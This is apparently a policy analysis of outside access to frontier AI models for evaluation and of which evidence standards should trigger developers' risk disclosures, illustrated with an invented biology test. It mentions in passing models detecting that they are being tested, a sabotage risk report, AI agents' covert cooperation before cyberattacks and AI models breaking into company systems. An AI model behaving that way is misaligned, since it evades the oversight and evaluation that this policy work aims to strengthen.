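The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both previously called AI safety institutes. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with both, and that outside testers received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. OpenAI reported outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what the cards included.

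People who can see a model's answers usually can't see its internal activity. *EvalDetectBench*, which two researchers at the UK institute helped to write, asks models directly whether they are in a test. Li and colleagues wanted to check the answers against the models' internal signals, but noted that this was not possible for closed frontier models.

METR's access has varied. To test Mythos 5.1, METR had ten working days with a version whose reasoning it could read. When reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that in October it began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

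In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR was quite unsure how to interpret much of it.

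OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September 2026, but in November the company announced a more limited programme with four outside groups. One, the non-profit research lab Transluce, will have six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. The public may therefore learn nothing from this work about OpenAI's most capable models while only OpenAI's staff can use them.

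Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six evaluators working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

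Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Talking to employees can reveal tests that an outsider would not know to request.

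### The dismissals at OpenAI

One dispute shows how sensitive those conversations can be. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to reports mentioned in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

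On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.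 The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Without the details of the investigation, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish an employee for sharing secrets, even with a safety evaluator. But whichever account is true, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. Written rules on what staff may share would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who deal with evaluators.

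### What an evaluation report should contain

*Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a test set-up unless it includes details of the elicitation. Readers also need several other details. The table shows a short report on an invented trial in which a developer tests whether its model helps novices complete a laboratory procedure.

| What to report | Entry in the invented report | What a reader can judge from it |
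|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | A version without refusal training, with web search; three weeks spent improving prompts | Whether an attacker could easily get more from the model |
| Number of trials | 120 people, one attempt each | How much chance could have affected the result |
| Comparison group | 60 people with the model and 60 with only the internet | Whether the model added anything |
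| Result and uncertainty | 12 people succeeded with the model and 9 without; ratio 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 2.9 | Which effects the trial could not rule out |
| What would change the conclusion | The developer will add safeguards unless it can rule out a doubling of the success rate | Whether the conclusion follows from the result |

The rule in the last row requires the developer to add safeguards, because the trial could not rule out a near tripling of the success rate. Without that rule, the developer could report that it found no significant difference and release the model as planned. The developer must write the rule before seeing the results, or it can choose one that the model has already passed. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons gave outsiders no such rule to check.

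An outside evaluator also needs to report what access it had and anything the developer removed. Transluce plans to do this using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and to list which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. Some details, such as the prompts that worked best, could help an attacker. A developer can give those to a regulator and still publish the number of trials, the comparison and the uncertainty.

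## Which evidence standard suits frontier AI disclosures

Developers often finish testing a model without knowing whether it has a dangerous capability. Legislators who want developers to disclose these inconclusive results have to decide how much evidence should trigger a report. Serious debate over this threshold began in 2024, when California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt to regulate catastrophic AI risk.

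### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that the bill singled out models for their cost and size, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He would accept California-only rules if they rested on "empirical evidence and science".

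In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener denied that his bill lacked empirical evidence. He pointed out that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises.

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics made a similar demand for evidence in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major legislation might do more harm than good if its drafters did not understand the risks. They did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be.

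Casper and colleagues argued in 2025 that the right evidence standard depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register a model or report on its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance about AI risks can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, none of which requires assuming that any particular risk is real.

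They also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to publish, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a technology can look safe until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. At 95 per cent confidence, nine successes in nine flights rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent.

Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the seventeen academics had industry ties that the academics' paper did not disclose. The academics later added a note acknowledging that some affiliations were unlisted, but did not name those affiliations. Readers may want to know this, but it doesn't settle whether the academics' argument is right.

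*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws take years. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it notes that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and that much of this information stays private. Developers therefore already hold some of the evidence that governments are waiting for.

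Disclosure may not resolve the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the new transparency and incident-reporting rules were too recent for anyone to know how useful they would be.

US federal policy on what counts as good evidence has also changed. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), the Biden administration issued a memorandum in 2021 that committed agencies to using the best available science and data. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew it and directed agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. An agency that applied the newer order strictly might give little weight to a developer's test of an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company could repeat it.

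### Where the two sides agree

In a 2024 paper, Bommasani and sixteen other academics wanted governments to have strong evidence before committing to far-reaching rules, but not to wait for it before asking questions. They said transparency requirements for advanced models would help people analyse the risks, and they wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of misuse. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a study of the subject from three experts with ties to the state, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure duties.

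In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues defended their broad view of evidence by pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. The analogy is a little weak, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has one for AI-assisted attacks. Their case for transparency is stronger. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the industry could disclose much more without sacrificing security or trade secrets.

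Newsom, the academics and their critics all support some disclosure before anyone has proved a catastrophic risk, but they disagree about which companies should have to disclose. According to the 2024 paper, there is "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds that governments use, and the criteria should be based on more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues replied that if a process rule covers the wrong company, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, a harm they consider negligible compared with the risks. They are right about a simple registration. A full report with a proper risk assessment is a greater burden, though still a far smaller one than a mistaken ban.

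### An inconclusive biology test

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. Before any testing, experts put the chance that it can at 5 per cent. The model beats most virologists on a written exam. In a small laboratory trial with a harmless virus, novices who use the model finish some steps sooner than novices with only the internet, but hardly anyone in either group completes the procedure. Specialists who try to misuse the model disagree about how much it helps them. The developer decides that the signs of danger and safety roughly cancel out, so its estimate stays at 5 per cent.

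Clearer results would have moved the estimate. The table uses the test from the earlier examples, with 80 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms, and the billion-dollar accident's thresholds of 1 per cent for a report and 25 per cent for a restriction:

| Result of the evaluation | Chance that the model has the capability | Report? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.2% | Yes, barely | No |
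| Inconclusive | 5% | Yes | No |
| Positive | 30% | Yes | Yes, narrowly |

Reporting after a negative result and restricting after a positive one are each worth only about 20% more than they cost. A report is worth $1.2 million on average and costs $1 million, while a restriction is worth about $237 million and costs $200 million.

These thresholds hold only if a model with the capability will cause the accident unless someone intervenes. If only half of such models would, both thresholds double, to 2 and 50 per cent. The developer would have no reason to report the negative result, and the regulator would have no reason to restrict the model after a positive one. The answers for the inconclusive result would stay the same. If only one capable model in ten would cause the accident, the reporting threshold rises to 10 per cent and even the inconclusive result falls below it, unless the possible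 loss is also much larger than $1 billion, as it could well be for a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

### Five standards compared

Suppose that developers evaluate 1,000 models like this one. Fifty have the capability, and a fifth of the results are inconclusive, whether or not the model is dangerous. Among the 50 dangerous models, the evaluation would give 32 positive results, 10 inconclusive ones and 8 negative ones. Among the 950 harmless models, it would give 76 positive, 190 inconclusive and 684 negative results. The table shows what would happen under each evidence standard if every developer ran the evaluation once:

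| Standard | Who reports | Reports | Dangerous models missed | Reports on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status alone | Every developer the law covers | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |
| Reasonable possibility | Developers with a positive or inconclusive result | 308 | 8 | 266 |
| Inability to rule the risk out | Every developer, because even a negative result leaves 1.2% | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |
| More likely than not | Nobody, because even a positive result gives only 30% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
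| Realised harm | Nobody until a model has helped to hurt someone | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Under a standard based on status alone, the developer in the invented case reports because it or its model is large, whatever the test shows. It cannot avoid the duty by refusing to test, unless the law lets it file an empty report. But it may not have to report until release, months after the worrying result. This standard also misses any dangerous model below the size threshold, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, so a threshold based on training compute may become a worse guide to what a model can do.

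Under a **reasonable possibility** standard, a developer reports once it has actual evidence that the model may have the capability. In the invented case, the novices' faster progress and the exam score are such evidence, even though other findings point the other way. A developer could argue that mixed results suggest nothing, so legislators would need to specify that mixed results count. This standard misses the eight dangerous models that passed the test, and it would also miss every dangerous model that nobody had tested.

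Requiring developers to report any risk they cannot rule out puts the burden of persuasion on them. If "ruled out" means a chance below 1 per cent, one clean test is not enough. Two independent clean tests would bring the chance down to about 0.3 per cent, so developers would have a reason to test more. Developers that had run no tests would also have to report. But the regulator would receive prompt reports on nearly every model, which would do little to help it decide which models to look at first. Drug companies raised a similar objection when the FDA proposed this wording in 2003. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the standard to decide on safeguards, where a mistake causes them some inconvenience and no regulator has to read a report.

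The "more likely than not" standard used in ordinary civil courts would keep the regulator uninformed in the invented case, because one positive result isn't enough to trigger a report. If every developer ran a second independent evaluation, two positives would raise the chance that a model is dangerous to 77 per cent, and the rule would catch about 20 of the 50 dangerous models with only six false alarms. But a developer with one positive result would have a reason not to run the second test, since another positive would trigger a report.

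Nobody over-reports under a **realised harm** standard, but the regulator learns about the danger from the attack, perhaps at the same time as everyone else. The standard is useless on its own for a harm that might kill thousands of people the first time it occurs. Reports of actual harm can still help prevent a second disaster, which is why most incident-reporting systems rely on them.

The comparison leaves three standards: reasonable possibility and the two under which everybody reports. On the figures from the billion-dollar accident, the 1,000 reports filed if everybody reports would bring a net benefit of $4 billion, slightly more than the $3.9 billion or so from the 308 filed under reasonable possibility. But that advantage disappears if the 692 extra reports make reviewers just over 2 per cent less likely to avert an accident, and the FDA's experience with uninformative safety reports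 suggests that the loss could easily be greater.

There are far fewer frontier models than drugs. If developers released 40 in a year, a "reasonable possibility" standard would produce about 12 reports at these rates, and a duty to report everything would produce 40. EPA handles more than 500 chemical notices a year. Regulators are more likely to be flooded with reports if legislators make developers report every worrying answer or failed safeguard separately, since a popular model might produce thousands. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that governments start with a narrow, precise list of reportable events and revise it as reports come in.

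### A graded scheme

Legislators could use more than one standard. They could ask every large developer for routine information, ask developers with worrying evidence to report it promptly, and require much stronger evidence before anyone restricts a model. Chemical and drug law already work roughly like this.

| Step | Trigger or evidence | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Routine report | The developer's size, with no evidence of danger | The public, with fuller details for an agency |
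| Prompt report | A reasonable possibility that the model has a listed capability | The agency, in confidence |
| Order for more tests | A prompt report that the agency finds credible | The agency |
| Public warning | Stronger evidence, and something people can usefully do about it | Those who can act on it |
| Restriction | Evidence strong enough to justify the cost | The public |

Routine reports mainly serve to stop developers from benefiting from ignorance. Each would state which tests the developer ran, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what it had not tested. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers should also explain how they use models internally, because this can help outsiders track emerging risks. This matters in the invented case if the developer's staff use the model for months before its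 release.

The developer would report the inconclusive biology result to the agency promptly, perhaps within 15 days. The agency could then order an independent test. If that test was as accurate as the first and always gave a clear answer, it would be worth about $5 million, because it could show that a restriction was justified. If the result was negative, the agency could close the file.

Even after a positive result, the agency should be slow to impose a $200 million restriction, because the test's false-alarm rate is uncertain. Cheaper measures need less evidence. If filters on biology questions cost $20 million and averted half of the billion-dollar loss, they would be worth having when the probability of that loss was above 4 per cent, so even the inconclusive result would justify them.

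Restricting access to a model can be very disruptive. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, because it was concerned about their cyber capabilities. Within hours the company had disabled both for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The government later lifted the restrictions.

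Public warnings are less useful for this kind of danger than for drugs. A patient can stop taking a tablet, but as the California report points out, people can't opt out of AI's effects on a whole society. A public announcement that a model might help someone make a pathogen would give people little to act on and might interest an attacker. A warning to companies that make DNA to order could be more useful, because they can screen customers more carefully.

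Developers will worry that a prompt report will be the first step towards a ban. Casper and colleagues answer that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, that will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from its own information. This argument is good for legislation but weaker for a nervous official reacting to a single alarming report. If officials overreacted to one false alarm in ten, as in the earlier example, the reporting threshold would be 17.5 per cent and the inconclusive result would no longer be worth reporting.

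Without some protection, developers may also avoid writing down worrying results. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies that an engineer's email about a design fault can help an opponent in court. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk before they have a way to reduce it. Legislators could borrow the FDA rule that a safety report is not an admission, but they should not protect developers from the consequences of ignoring what they reported.

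### Dangerous details and trade secrets

A useful report on the biology test would explain which steps the model helped with and which prompts worked best, but an attacker would want the same information.

The workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. Some wanted several levels of access, depending on each reader's legal role and security clearance. In the invented case, the public could learn how many novices took part in the developer's test of the model, that the result was inconclusive and that the developer had added safeguards. The agency would also learn which steps went faster. Only a few cleared biologists would see the prompts.

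Computer-security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. The California report recommends similar advance notice for specific vulnerabilities in AI models. This works when a developer can block a prompt or patch a program, but a method for growing a pathogen can't be patched, so it would have to stay secret indefinitely.

An agency that stored every developer's most alarming results would be an attractive target for spies and thieves. The worry is plausible because AI models broke into several companies' systems in 2026. The agency could keep only short notices and read the sensitive details at each developer's offices, but this would make it harder for reviewers to compare companies.

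Trade secrets are easier to protect. The California report argues that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can give more sensitive information to a government that keeps it secure. A biology result seldom reveals how to train a better model, but a report on how much AI has sped up the developer's own research might. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on that subject for this reason.

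Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms. They can't do this if only an agency sees the evidence. The agency can publish summaries that don't name the developer, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one a summary describes.

The thresholds, at least, can be public, because officials can publish the kinds of result that would lead to a further test or a restriction without revealing anything about how to build a weapon. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar results alike.

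### Smaller developers

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a $1 million report is a minor expense for a company that trains one. The same report could ruin a 20-person firm that adapts someone else's model. The graded scheme would spare small firms the routine reports, much as US workplace-safety rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping.

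Exempting small firms from prompt reports would be harder to defend. If a small firm finds that its specialised biology model can help a novice grow a pathogen, the danger does not depend on the firm's revenue. A duty triggered by evidence costs nothing to a firm that has none. A first notice could be short, and the regulator could ask for more only if the finding looked serious. For comparison, chemical companies spend about $5,000 on the average notice to EPA.

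This would partly answer Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, because a dangerous model would no longer be overlooked just for being small. A small firm could still avoid the duty by not testing. Legislators might require a cheap standard test for models trained on certain biological data, or pay a public institute to run it. The California report suggests that states could use federal AI institutions' expertise for standardised evaluations.

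Size will probably remain the trigger for routine reports, because a developer learns what a model can do only after building it. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities could not require anyone to prepare the tests in advance.

### Whether anyone can act on the reports

The California report warns that an agency needs staff and money to investigate the reports it receives, and cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory incident reports. There would be far fewer reports about frontier models, but their reviewers would need to understand both AI and virology. If the law allowed it to share the details, the receiving office could pass a biology finding to public-health or security agencies, as the California report recommends for reports of harm.

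The US government has shown that it can intervene quickly. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public in July. But OpenAI was willing to cooperate, and a state office that receives confidential reports may have neither the experts to make a similar request nor the power to make a company comply.

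Other critics, who fear catastrophe, object that starting with disclosure and adding binding rules later is too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes this objection to Amodei's earlier support for starting with transparency. Amodei himself estimated that "powerful AI" was only one or two years away, and governments rarely write and pass a major law that fast. He has since proposed much more than transparency.

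Legislators could save time by deciding on the response before the evidence arrives. The seventeen academics proposed a blueprint for this that would match conditions, such as a specific model capability, to possible policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a capability is can still agree on what to do if it appears. For the biology model, a law might require an independent test within 30 days of an inconclusive result, and delay general release after two positive results until the developer shows that its safeguards work.
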